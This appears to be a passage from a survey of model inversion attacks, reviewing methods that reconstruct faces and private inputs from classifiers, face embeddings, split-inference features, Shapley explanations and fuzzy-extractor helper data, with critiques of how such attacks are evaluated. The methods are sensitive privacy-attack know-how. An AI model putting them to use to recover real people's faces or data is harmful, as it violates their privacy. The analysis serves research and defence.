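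Wang and colleagues checked whether each reconstruction showed the right person by comparing it with the victim's other photographs, using the target recogniser and three others. The victims came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of public figures. For embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, 94.7% of these comparisons were matches. Random faces from the same generator matched only 0.06% of the time, so the identity came from the embedding. Ten participants also saw reconstructions from PartialFace, a recogniser designed to resist inversion, and picked the right person out of three in about 80% of cases.

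Wang and colleagues also conclude that matching the generator's training data to the victims helps very little. They compared victims from LFW with victims from CelebA-HQ, which they had used to train the generator.

| Target recogniser | LFW victims | CelebA-HQ victims |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 75% | 85% |
| ArcFace | 95% | 95% |
| DCTDP | 93% | 90% |
| PartialFace | 84% | 87% |

The conclusion holds for ArcFace, but FaceNet's gain of ten points is substantial. DCTDP did slightly worse on the matched victims, which may be because CelebA-HQ is a harder test. Real photographs of the same person matched 97% of the time in CelebA-HQ, compared with 99% in LFW.

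The generator also stayed the same throughout, and both collections show public figures, so this comparison does not test a badly matched generator. Wang and colleagues tested groups that CelebA-HQ may represent poorly. On ArcFace, the match rate was 93.6% for 20 people from racial minorities and 96.6% for 20 older people, close to the overall rate. The researchers attribute this to the variety in the pool, which lets the search start from a face similar to the target's.

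There are good reasons why attacks on embeddings might need less help from auxiliary data than attacks on class labels. A label from a list of 1,000 names carries only about 10 bits, whereas a typical embedding describes one particular face with 512 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 32-bit precision. A classifier is also trained only to separate its own 1,000 people, so it can ignore any feature that doesn't help with that. A recogniser must work on faces that weren't in its training data, so its similarity score is more likely to rise gradually as a candidate gets closer to the victim. If it does, the generator is needed mainly to keep the image realistic. DiffMI's results are therefore weak evidence that attacks on classifiers could also work without matched photographs.

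### Using only the model's parameters

DeepInversion replaces public photographs with the statistics stored in a network's normalisation layers, and needs no generator. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Dreaming to Distill* as a way to train a new network when the original training images are unavailable. The statistics are running averages of the mean and variance of each channel in a layer's output. They come from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and variance over the current batch of images.

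The attacker starts with a batch of noise images, assigns each one a class, and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent. The loss combines the usual classification and smoothness terms with

R(x̂) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x̂) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖v_l(x̂) − s_l‖

where μ_l and v_l are the means and variances that the current batch produces in layer l, and m_l and s_l are the stored ones. Suppose that a channel responds to curved edges and had a mean of 0.4 on the training images. If the noise images give it a mean of 0.02, the gradient will change the pixels until more curved edges appear. An image that fools only the final layer usually causes unusual activity in earlier layers, so this term makes such images expensive.

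ResNet-50, a common image classifier, stores 26,560 means and as many variances. These are averages over the whole training set, so matching them can make an image look like typical training data, but not like a particular person or photograph. Class-specific detail has to come from the classification term, which naturally produces a class representative. The method also needs a model that stores these averages. Most vision transformers do not, because they use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for each input.

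Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered actual training images from the parameters alone. Their attack builds on an earlier theorem about where training ends up. It applies to a network f(θ; x) that separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, under these conditions:

- The network is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Fully connected networks with ReLU activations qualify if they have no bias terms after the first layer.
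- Training minimises the logistic loss by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- At some point the loss becomes low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly.

If training then continues indefinitely, the parameters keep growing, but their direction converges. After rescaling, the limit satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, for this problem:

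minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

One of those conditions is

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The parameters θ are therefore a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. The attacker knows θ and can compute the gradient for any candidate image, so they adjust a set of candidate images and their weights until the sum nearly equals θ.

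A network with one hidden layer shows why this can reveal separate images. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is the input image multiplied by a number, or zero if the neuron is inactive for that image. Each neuron's weights are therefore a mixture of training images. Different neurons are active for different images, so the attacker gets many different mixtures of the same images and can try to separate them.

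Haim and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images, to separate animals from vehicles or odd digits from even ones, and recovered close copies of dozens of the training images. The animal and vehicle images came from CIFAR-10 and were 32 × 32 pixels, in colour. A network of this size has about 4.1 million parameters, while 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million colour values, so the attacker has more equations, one per parameter, than unknown colour values.

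Large face classifiers are much further from meeting the theorem's conditions. They have many classes, train on small random batches of photographs, and usually contain layers or biases that break homogeneity. Even where the theorem applies, λᵢ is zero unless the example lies exactly on the margin, where yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) = 1, so the equation contains no information about examples off the margin. The theorem also does not guarantee that the training images are the only solution, or that gradient descent will find them. But the experiments show that particular training images can be recovered from a network's parameters without outside pictures to supply the detail.

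### Auxiliary data from a generative model

In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use generative AI to produce the images or texts that the attacker lacks. Their attacker has score-only access and knows what each class means, and the private data is an input that the target has processed. To attack a classifier of animals and vehicles, they ask Stable Diffusion XL for realistic pictures of cats, trucks and so on, typically 150 to 500 per class. For text, GPT-4 writes the examples. The attacker discards any example that the target puts in the wrong class.

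Generated pictures tend to be unusually clear examples of their class. The attacker therefore adds increasing amounts of noise to some of them until the target's prediction changes, and keeps the noisy versions made before the change. The attacker also removes examples whose scores are outliers, then trains an inversion model to reproduce each example from the target's confidence scores. When the target later processes a private input, the attacker feeds the resulting scores to the inversion model.

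Ye and colleagues compared this with inversion models trained on the target's real training set and with others trained on random pixels or words. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions, where lower is better.

| Target's task | Real training data | Generated data | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.042 | 0.061 | 1.201 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.283 | 0.316 | 0.572 |
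| Skin cancer | 0.168 | 0.174 | 0.220 |
| BBC news topics | 0.475 | 0.627 | 1.469 |
| Film reviews | 0.826 | 0.883 | 1.611 |

Generated data came close to the real training set, especially for images. Removing the added noise raised the error for skin cancer from 0.17 to 0.54.

It is less clear how much the target contributed. Ye and colleagues also report how often the reconstructions fall in the right class, but they use the target itself to classify them. The attacker can already read the likely class from the confidence scores, and could return any generated picture of that class. This would be a natural imputation baseline, but the table includes nothing similar. Ye and colleagues' own label-only attack works this way. The attacker picks a generated example of the predicted class at random, so a reconstructed cat comes from the generator and contains almost nothing from the target.

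The text results are harder to interpret. One film review begins "If the crew behind zombie chronicles ever read this", and its reconstruction begins "If the crew behind monster the read this". The target model has only two classes, and their scores add up to 1, so the attacker effectively receives a single number. At ordinary precision, that number holds at most 32 bits, enough to choose about three words from a vocabulary of 1,000, so the scores alone can hardly have determined the wording. The reviews come from IMDB, a public dataset. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have seen it in training, but that would not explain how the attack found this particular review.

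The researchers made a new image set, PET, to test the attack on images the generator had not seen. It consists of frames from ten videos of cats, dogs and birds, some downloaded and some recorded by the team. The attack had an error of 0.054, and the target model classified 69% of the reconstructions correctly. Using a new set makes it unlikely that the generator had memorised the frames, but any large image generator has seen many other images of cats, dogs and birds.

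The method therefore relies on a pretrained generator's training data instead of a separate auxiliary dataset. Ye and colleagues assume that this training data probably covers the kind of data that the target was trained on. That is reasonable for their tasks, where a short prompt describes each class, and the method makes the attack much easier for someone who has no dataset. For a staff face classifier, the prompt would have to be an employee's name. The generator could draw that person's face without the classifier if it had already learned it, and would otherwise draw a stranger.

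## Whether reconstructions come from the model or from the auxiliary data

A good face generator produces believable faces regardless of what the target model leaks, so a convincing reconstruction may show the wrong person. Wen and colleagues test for this in several ways in their benchmark of ten attacks, which includes DeepInversion, KEDMI, PLG-MI and GMI (under the name Revealer). They trained face classifiers to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA and gave the attacker 30,000 photographs of other people.

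### Replacing the auxiliary images

If an attack only fills in faces from its auxiliary set, its results should depend heavily on that set. Wen and colleagues replaced the auxiliary CelebA photographs with FFHQ. For classifiers trained on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes, they replaced auxiliary images of the other five with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They describe the resulting drop in the GAN-based attacks' performance as moderate and conclude that these attacks do more than copy from the auxiliary data.

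This is weak evidence, because FFHQ also contains faces. An attack that drew random faces without using the target would also give similar results after the swap, since random FFHQ faces look about as realistic as random CelebA ones. Only a comparison with pictures made without the target can rule this out. GMI passed such a comparison in its original tests, where faces generated from public photographs alone had an attack accuracy of 0%.

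Inv-Alignment, which trains a decoder to turn the target's confidence scores back into images, did slightly better with the mismatched data. Its FID was 330 with CIFAR-100 and 358 with auxiliary data from the same distribution as the private images. But both scores are very poor, and the difference may be noise, since the same attack's FID ranged from 230 to 362 with no clear pattern across face classifiers trained on different numbers of photographs.

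### A planted black square

Wen and colleagues tested this more directly by training a classifier on 20,000 CelebA photographs, some of which had a black square of 16 × 16 pixels in the bottom right corner. DeepInversion and Revealer clearly reproduced the square, but Inv-Alignment never did, even though its auxiliary data included photographs with the square.

DeepInversion uses no auxiliary images, so the black square in its reconstructions must have come from the target model. Revealer's result is harder to interpret because it depends on the generator's training data. A generator trained only on clean faces would be unlikely to produce a black square. If the training faces had the square, the generator could produce it without information from the target model, which would only have to give images with the square a higher score.

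Inv-Alignment failed because of a weakness in the attack, so its failure does not mean that the model had retained nothing. The successes are also limited evidence, because the same square appeared in the same place in many photographs, which makes it far easier to recover than a scar or an earring visible in only one.

### Changing what the target model stores

DeepInversion gets much of its information from the averages and variances in batch-normalisation layers. Wen and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers with the parameters of these layers fixed, so the layers could not adapt to the private photographs. DeepInversion's FID rose from 287 to 373 with 1,000 training photographs and from 235 to 312 with 20,000.

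The attack evidently uses these statistics, but the experiment may exaggerate their value. DeepInversion was still fitting its reconstructions to the fixed values, which did not describe the private photographs and could have made the results worse. DeepDream, which does not use the statistics, scored 337 and 370 on the ordinary classifiers. So with 1,000 photographs, using the wrong statistics seems to have given worse results than using none.

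Another experiment kept the attack and the private photographs the same but changed how the target classifier was trained. One classifier was trained from scratch, and the other was first pretrained on separate data. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of PLG-MI's reconstructions looked more like the original photograph. With 1,000 private photographs, it chose the one from the pretrained classifier 98.5% of the time. In a separate comparison, the researchers narrowed the target's last feature layer from 2,048 numbers to 512 or 128. GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the widest version 88% of the time and the one from the narrowest 1% of the time.

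The target model therefore has a large effect on what PLG-MI produces, but not all of that effect comes from private information. A pretrained classifier also contains knowledge from its earlier training data, which can make a reconstruction sharper without revealing more about the person.

### Reconstructions that fool the evaluation classifier

A reconstruction can carry a strong signal from the target and still not look like the person, because some patterns that raise the target's score mean nothing to a human viewer. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) compares such images to Type I adversarial examples, which are changed so much that they look like something else, though the classifier's answer stays the same. In the more familiar Type II, a change too small to notice makes the classifier give a different answer.

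Patterns that fool one classifier often fool another trained on similar data for the same task. An evaluation classifier is trained to recognise the same people from the same photographs as the target classifier, so it may accept the image because of the same misleading patterns.

To test this, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not show the intended person and passed them to evaluation classifiers. For comparison, they assigned names from the private set to random FFHQ photographs. With PPA on FaceScrub, one evaluation classifier accepted 89% of the failed reconstructions and 0.9% of the random photographs. A second, with a different architecture, accepted 74% and 0.2%. With PLG-MI on CelebA, the figures were 98% and 0%.

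The random photographs also serve as an imputation baseline. Ordinary faces almost never pass, which confirms that high attack accuracy comes from the target model. But the photographs do not prove that every failed reconstruction passed because of meaningless patterns. The attack had selected its images for high scores, so some may have had a real but weak resemblance to the intended person. A stricter comparison would use strangers whom the target model naturally mistakes for that person.

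Ho and colleagues then replaced the evaluation classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images and text. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the intended person and asked whether all the pictures showed the same person. The table gives the share of reconstructions that the classifier and Gemini each matched to the intended person. The target model was a ResNet-18 for FaceScrub and a VGG16 for CelebA.

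| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's photographs | Evaluation classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91% | 28% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 73% | 2% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 99% | 74% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 89% | 48% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | CelebA | 73% | 70% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 42% | 38% |

MetFaces is a set of 1,336 faces from works of art. With a generator trained on it, IF-GMI succeeded 73% of the time by the standard measure, but Gemini matched only 1.6% of the results to the target person. Gemini wrongly matched real photographs of different FaceScrub people more often, 4.4% of the time. The attack had produced images that two classifiers labelled as the target, but it had recovered almost no recognisable faces.

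In the PLG-MI rows, switching the auxiliary data from CelebA to FFHQ lowered the attack's success by only 10 points when measured by attack accuracy, but by 25 points when judged by Gemini. The matched photographs therefore contributed more to the likeness than the standard measure indicated.

The false-positive rate is the share of reconstructions rejected by Gemini that the evaluation classifier accepted. It was 90% for PPA in the first row and 99% for PLG-MI with CelebA. The classifier and Gemini can also disagree about individual images when their overall acceptance rates are similar. For KEDMI, these rates were 73% and 70%, but the classifier accepted 70% of the images that Gemini rejected and rejected 25% of those that Gemini accepted.

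These rates depend on Gemini's judgments, which are often wrong. Ho and colleagues checked Gemini on 215 reconstructions for which at least three of four people had given the same answer. It accepted 95% of the reconstructions that people accepted, but also 23% of those they rejected. If its error rates were the same on PPA's images, PPA's score of 28% would correspond to a true rate of about 8%. The error rates must vary between attacks, though, since Gemini accepted fewer than 2% of the MetFaces images.

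A separate comparison with human judgement gave false-positive rates of 15% for Gemini and 44% for the standard classifiers. The 44% rate is much lower than most of the rates measured against Gemini. Different attacks or images may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that human judges would find a rate of 90% or 99%.

False positives also affect how defences rank. When the target was a ResNet-101, TL-DMI cut PPA's attack accuracy from 85% to 34%, but the share of reconstructions that Gemini accepted fell only from 29% to 25%. RoLSS, which removes some shortcut connections between a network's layers, looked weaker than TL-DMI by attack accuracy, at 43%, but stronger by Gemini's acceptance rate, at 19%. TL-DMI seems mainly to have reduced the number of reconstructions that the evaluation classifier wrongly accepted.

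Evaluation classifiers can also understate an attack's success. When Smith and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained evaluation classifier, measured attack accuracy against the undefended FaceScrub model fell sharply, as expected if the original classifier had been counting false positives. But on CelebA, it rose slightly for the undefended model, from 46% to 52%, and from 27% to 73% for an adversarially trained target. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluation classifier as ground truth, and the results do not justify applying a fixed discount to published attack accuracies.

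### A likeness or a stored photograph

A reconstructed portrait can be recognisable without matching any photograph in the training set. Wen and colleagues measured coverage, the share of training photographs matched by at least one reconstruction. They made as many reconstructions as there were training photographs and matched each one to the photograph of the same person with the lowest mean squared error between pixels.

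The last two columns come from simple arithmetic. Coverage is lowest when all of a person's reconstructions match the same photograph. If n reconstructions instead match n photographs at random, expected coverage is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

| Training photographs | Per person | Revealer | KEDMI | PLG-MI | Lowest possible | Random matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
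| 2,000 | 2 | 61% | 55% | 56% | 50% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 44% | 30% | 32% | 20% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 37% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 65% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 32% | 15% | 14% | 5% | 64% |

The 100% in the first row is automatic, because each person has only one photograph to match. Random matching would also produce part of the later fall, but the attacks score well below random matching. With 20 photographs per person, the closest matches to PLG-MI's 20 reconstructions included fewer than three different photographs on average, as would be expected if the attack kept producing nearly the same portrait.

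High coverage alone is not evidence that an attack succeeded. The early pixel attack produces meaningless images, yet it covered 55% of the 20,000 photographs as measured by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. PLG-MI covered 19% by the same measure. Coverage also rises when an attacker makes more pictures. Generating up to 40,000 images with DeepInversion instead of 20,000 increased coverage but barely changed image quality.

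Wen and colleagues link the recovery of individual photographs to memorisation. They define a photograph's memorisation score as

Pr(correct when the photograph is in the training set) − Pr(correct when it is left out)

where "correct" means that the trained model gives the photograph the right name. The average score fell from 1.00 with 1,000 training photographs to 0.30 with 20,000. With one photograph per person, a score near 1 is almost guaranteed, because leaving it out means that the model never learns that person's name.

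The researchers then took 1,000 photographs, reconstructed them from classifiers trained on six different amounts of data, and asked GPT-4o which version looked most like the original. Random choice would select each version 17% of the time. For Revealer, GPT-4o chose the version from the smallest training set 34% of the time and the one from the largest 5%. Revealer's FID improved from 117 with the smallest training set to 93 with the largest. More training data therefore made the reconstructions more typical of the private set as a whole, but less like the individual photographs.

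Memorisation may not be the cause, because the number of photographs per person changed at the same time. A portrait based on one photograph will resemble it more closely than a portrait based on 20 would. The trend also did not hold for PLG-MI when the target was a Swin transformer. GPT-4o chose the reconstructions from 2,000 photographs (37%) more often than those from 1,000 (12%). In all these tests the researchers used the private photographs to select the closest reconstructions, which a real attacker could not do.

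Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, score an attack from the point of view of each training image. They match every reconstruction to its nearest training image by LPIPS distance. One version of their score is

(1/N) Σᵢ 1/(dᵢ + c)

where N is the number of training images, dᵢ is the distance from image i to the closest reconstruction matched to it, and c is a constant that keeps very small distances from dominating. An image with no match contributes zero. Repeating a good reconstruction therefore adds nothing, while matching a new training image raises the score.

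On a face classifier trained on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people, PPA had an attack accuracy of 97.7% but a coverage of 32%. Li and colleagues measured coverage in a network's features, so this figure can't be compared with those in the table. They then added pictures from a second generator, fine-tuned with gradients from the target. Coverage rose to 39% and their own score rose from 0.52 to 0.71, while attack accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On a classifier of dog breeds, PPA had an attack accuracy of 46% and a coverage of 6%.

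Li and colleagues found that most training images had no match and call these images difficult to attack, but their measurement doesn't establish that. If an attacker makes 20 pictures of someone who has 50 photographs in the training set, at least 30 photographs will go unmatched however good the pictures are. A photograph may also go unmatched because another one is slightly closer to the generated picture. A match means only that no other training image was nearer, so the two pictures may still look quite different. Some generated dogs had the same posture and surroundings as the photographs they matched, but among 18,780 photographs a generated dog could resemble one by chance. Running the same generator without the target model would show how often that happens.

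High attack accuracy is evidence that the model leaks information about a class. If the class is a person and human judges recognise the face, this is a serious loss of privacy. However, attack accuracy cannot establish that a particular training photograph has leaked, because one good portrait repeated 50 times scores as well as 50 recovered photographs. To establish that, a reconstruction must match details of one photograph more closely than pictures generated without the target model do.

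## Partial access: intermediate features, explanations and quantised models

The main example of grey-box, or partial, access is split inference, or collaborative inference. A phone or camera runs the first layers of a network, called the client, and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns a prediction. The photograph never leaves the device, so people often describe this as private.

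The attacker is usually whoever runs the server, and they try to recover an input that the model has processed, such as a photograph, whether or not it was in the training set. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers but not the server's operator, because the server has to decrypt the features to use them. Since each attack targets one particular input, researchers can compare the reconstruction with the original instead of relying on an evaluation classifier.

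### Three attacks on split inference

He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, describe attacks for three levels of access to the client.

An attacker who knows the client's parameters needs no auxiliary data. They have received the features z = f(x), where f is the client and x is the private photograph, and they look for an image with the same features:

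minimise over x̂: ‖f(x̂) − z‖² + λ TV(x̂)

Total variation (TV) is the usual penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The attacker starts with a meaningless image, runs it through the client model, and uses gradients to adjust the pixels until its features match the observed ones. Adjusting pixels freely produces noise when the attacker has only a class score to raise, but here the attacker has thousands of feature values to match, and the early layers of a network preserve much of an image's layout.

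The second attacker can query the client but not read its parameters, perhaps because they can feed their own photographs to the app. They record the features of each auxiliary photograph xⱼ and train an inverse network g to turn features back into photographs:

minimise over g: Σⱼ ‖g(f(xⱼ)) − xⱼ‖²

Training takes time, but afterwards each victim's photograph requires only one pass through g.

The third attacker cannot see the client's parameters or query it, but has the server's half of the network. They keep the server's layers fixed and train an imitation client on labelled auxiliary images until the combined network predicts the right labels. The server's layers work only with features like those the real client produces, so training pushes the imitation to produce similar features. The attacker then runs the optimisation attack through the imitation, much as others use surrogates to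 attack classifiers. The match is imperfect because clients that compute different features can still lead to the same labels.

Auxiliary data thus makes up for missing access. The first attacker needs none, the second needs photographs like the victim's, and the third needs photographs with labels for the same task.

### Adding auxiliary data to full knowledge of the client

Auxiliary data can also help an attacker who already has the client's parameters. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) compared two attackers with full knowledge of the client. One used optimisation without auxiliary data, and the other used an inverse network. The client was the first part of a ResNet-18, which turned each 64 × 64 photograph into 8,192 numbers. To save bandwidth, it sent only the largest 5% (409 values) and their positions.

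Other researchers had suggested that sending fewer numbers would also protect privacy. Hoefler and colleagues tested this by inverting the values and the positions separately. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the reconstruction and the original, where 1 means identical.

| What the client sends | Optimisation | Inverse network |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.436 | 0.559 |
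| Largest 5%, with positions | 0.213 | 0.435 |
| Positions only | 0.059 | 0.428 |
| Random positions | 0.036 | 0.142 |

The inverse network did almost as well with the positions alone as with both positions and values. A list of 409 positions out of 8,192 takes at most about 2,350 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for all the features at 16-bit precision. The client therefore sent far less data without a comparable gain in privacy.

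The inverse networks in the table were trained on 100,000 images. When trained on only 100, the inverse network scored 0.173 on positions alone, well above the 0.059 for optimisation. However, always returning the same average image would score 0.145, so the positions added little to the score of the network trained on 100 images, and the optimisation attack did worse than this simple guess.

Optimisation failed partly because its loss used the listed positions crudely, favouring candidate images with large values at those positions and small ones elsewhere. On face photographs, it even scored higher with scrambled positions than with the true ones (0.161 against 0.076). The performance gap between optimisation and the inverse network was much smaller when the client sent all its features, so the benefit of auxiliary data depends on what the client sends.

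The auxiliary images did not have to show the same classes of object as the private ones. An inverse network worked just as well on classes missing from its training data (0.423) as on classes it had been trained on (0.405), although all the images came from the same collection.

Hoefler and colleagues also checked whether reconstructed faces showed the right person, using a face recogniser to match each reconstruction to one of 211 people in FaceScrub. With positions alone, the closest match was correct 24.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. The rate was still 20.8% when the inverse network had trained on none of those people. When the researchers shuffled the positions in blocks, SSIM was 0.50 but the match rate fell to 1.1%, so the attacker could get a generic face but not the person's identity.

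### Splitting the network deeper

Companies can also choose where to split the network. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, trained inverse networks on features from many depths. They treated a mean squared error below 0.02 as a good reconstruction. For a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.014 at depth 17, 0.049 at depth 26 and 0.137 at depth 39.

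Depth alone did not protect the other networks in the same way. In IR-152, whose shortcut connections carry earlier features forward, the error stayed around 0.018 from block 25 to block 48, then rose to 0.055 at block 49. Images could be reconstructed accurately even from the last layer of a small vision transformer, because it kept a separate vector for each of 256 image patches.

Liu and colleagues explain the jump by how tightly the features of each class cluster. For class c, they measure

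R_c² = (1/N_c) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μ_c‖²

where the sum covers the N_c images in the class, zᵢ holds the features of image i, and μ_c is the average of those features. When R_c² is small, every cat has nearly the same features, so the server can tell that the photograph shows a cat but learns little about which one. Developers can compute R_c² at each depth to help choose a split. It is a guide, not a guarantee, because the full bound on the attacker's uncertainty is hard to estimate.

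A stronger inverse network did not remove this protection. Improvements to the attack lowered the error by about 33% at block 40 of IR-152 (from 0.018 to 0.012), but by only about 14% at block 50 (from 0.057 to 0.049). But splitting IR-152 at block 49 puts 78% of the model's parameters on the device, which defeats much of the purpose of using a server. For VGG19, putting 2.5% of the parameters on the device was enough to reach the range where reconstructions began to fail.

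Past this point, reconstructions increasingly resemble the attacker's own data. The training loss for an inverse network explains why. The network that minimises the squared error is

g(z) = E[x | z]

which is the average of all auxiliary images that have features z. If the features determine the photograph, there is little left to average over. If they reveal only its rough class, the network returns a typical auxiliary image.

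An experiment with handwriting shows this drift. The target model recognised handwritten Japanese characters, while the attackers trained one inverse network on digits and another on Latin letters. At shallow depths, both networks reconstructed the Japanese characters accurately. From around depth 43, the one trained on digits tended to produce shapes like a 0, and the one trained on letters produced shapes like a D.

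Liu and colleagues give detailed error values for a separate model, a VGG19 that recognised digits. The columns show what the inverse network trained on.

| Depth | Digits | Latin letters | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| 26 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 39 | 0.0041 | 0.0075 | 0.0085 |
| 43 | 0.0063 | 0.0175 | 0.0211 |
| 52 | 0.0294 | 0.0562 | 0.0603 |

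At depth 17, an attacker with Japanese characters as auxiliary data reconstructed digits about as well as an attacker with digits. At depth 43, the attacker with Japanese characters had more than three times the error of the attacker with digits. Distribution shift therefore matters most when the features contain little information about the particular input.

### Explanations returned with predictions

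Some services return an explanation with each prediction, and the explanation can also reveal the input. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews several attacks in which someone steals, intercepts or finds a report that a service produced for another person.

A saliency map has the same spatial layout as the photograph it explains. Zhao and colleagues trained an inverse network on predictions together with these maps, and it reconstructed images better than one trained on predictions alone. Turning explanations off does not fully prevent this, because the attacker could train a surrogate model to estimate the missing maps, and this still improved the reconstructions. Both attacks needed an auxiliary dataset.

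Shapley values can give away even more. They divide a prediction among the input's features, showing how far each one moved the prediction from its average. Take a linear model, f(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, and an explainer that treats the features as independent. The exact Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

where mⱼ is the feature's average. Rearranging gives the private value:

xⱼ = mⱼ + φⱼ / wⱼ

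Suppose a bank's model adds £0.20 to a customer's credit limit for every pound of income, and the average income is £30,000. If a customer's report shows that income raised their limit by £2,000, their income is £30,000 + £2,000 / 0.20 = £40,000. An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the average can work out both without auxiliary data by making two queries with different incomes, because the reported contribution φⱼ is a straight-line function of the income xⱼ.

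According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that this kind of recovery is exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. Real services often use more complex models and only approximate the Shapley values. Luo and colleagues tested services from Google, Microsoft and IBM by sending their own inputs and learning to recover inputs from the explanations. They recovered important features more reliably, which fits the formula, since a feature with zero weight always has a Shapley value of zero. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable.

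To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to run the same attack with and without it. Duddu and Boutet found that explanations were better than predictions alone for inferring race or sex, even when the model had never received those attributes. Other features were correlated with race and sex, so an attacker who already knew those features might make the same inference without any explanation. The comparison alone therefore does not show how much private information the explanation added.

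### Stored face embeddings

DiffMI uses a face-recognition model's gradients to invert the embeddings that the system stores. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, assume an attacker who has only query access and public photographs, and test inversion on embeddings with a protection scheme applied.

Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hashing doesn't work directly for faces, because two photographs of the same person give slightly different embeddings and therefore unrelated hashes. A fuzzy extractor stores a hash together with a helper value that corrects small differences. One such scheme, Facial-FE, rounds an embedding x to the nearest point c on a regular grid called a lattice, then stores the offset s = c − x and a hash of x and s.

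With a single number and a grid of multiples of 10, x = 47 gives c = 50 and s = 3. If the user's next photograph gives 45, the system adds 3, rounds 48 to 50, and subtracts 3 to get 47 again, so the hash matches. But anyone who steals the offset learns that x ends in 7. In one version of Facial-FE, most entries of c are zero, so the offset contains much of the embedding with its signs reversed.

The attack, PIPE, collects the offsets of public photographs and trains a diffusion model to generate a face from an offset. Prabhakar and colleagues trained it on CelebA and tested it on 1,000 other people from each of three collections. The original recogniser accepted over 99% of the reconstructions for one version of Facial-FE and 61% to 67% for two others. It accepted random strangers about 1% of the time. The results varied little between collections. For the harder of the two unrandomised versions,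 the rate was 65% on CelebA and LFW and 62% on CASIA-WebFace.

Randomising the scheme did not help much either. Suppose the system uses a random grid point, 120, instead of the nearest one. The stored offset is then 120 − 47 = 73, but subtracting 70, the nearest multiple of 10, gives 3 again. Three older attacks succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on CelebA against the randomised scheme, while PIPE, which removes the randomness this way, succeeded 66.5% of the time.

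These rates measure how often a reconstruction could pass a face check, not how often it looks like the victim. The same recogniser produced the embeddings and evaluated the reconstructions, and it accepted some faces that looked unlike the original.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose an alternative, Snapper-FE, which rounds the embedding, splits it into blocks and stores only the blocks' hashes and the keys for those hashes. PIPE did no better than random guessing against it. But on CelebA, the system accepted the right person less often (83.5% of the time, down from 91.1%) and strangers more often (4.0%, up from 0.6%). Instead of using PIPE, an attacker might guess a block's value and check it against the stored hash. The security proof rules this out only if real faces vary enough within each block, which the researchers did not measure.

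### Quantised models

Developers often quantise a model before installing it on a phone, rounding its weights and internal values so that they take up less memory. Apart from limits on the largest and smallest values, quantisation with step s replaces a number v with

Q(v) = s · round(v / s)

With a rounding step of 0.1, both 0.31 and 0.34 become 0.3. A small change to the image therefore usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero. This can stop a white-box attack even though the attacker has the whole quantised model.

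Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, ran the original version of PLG-MI, the only white-box attack they tested, on palmprint classifiers quantised to 8 bits. The gradient was zero for a vision transformer, and the software could not compute one for a ResNet-50. This failure does not show that quantisation removed the private information, because attackers can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients, as Liu and Zhu do to tune quantised models.

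Attacks that rely on queries do not need the target's gradients. Liu and Zhu reduced ResNet-50 classifiers from full precision to 4 bits and attacked them with RL-MIA, which uses confidence scores. The next table shows the results. An attack counted as successful only if both the target and a separate evaluation classifier recognised the intended person.

| Private data | Target's accuracy | Attack success |
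|---|---|---|
| Faces | 79% → 74% | 58% → 54% |
| Palmprints | 99% → 60% | 54% → 32% |
| Irises | 95% → 21% | 91% → 34% |

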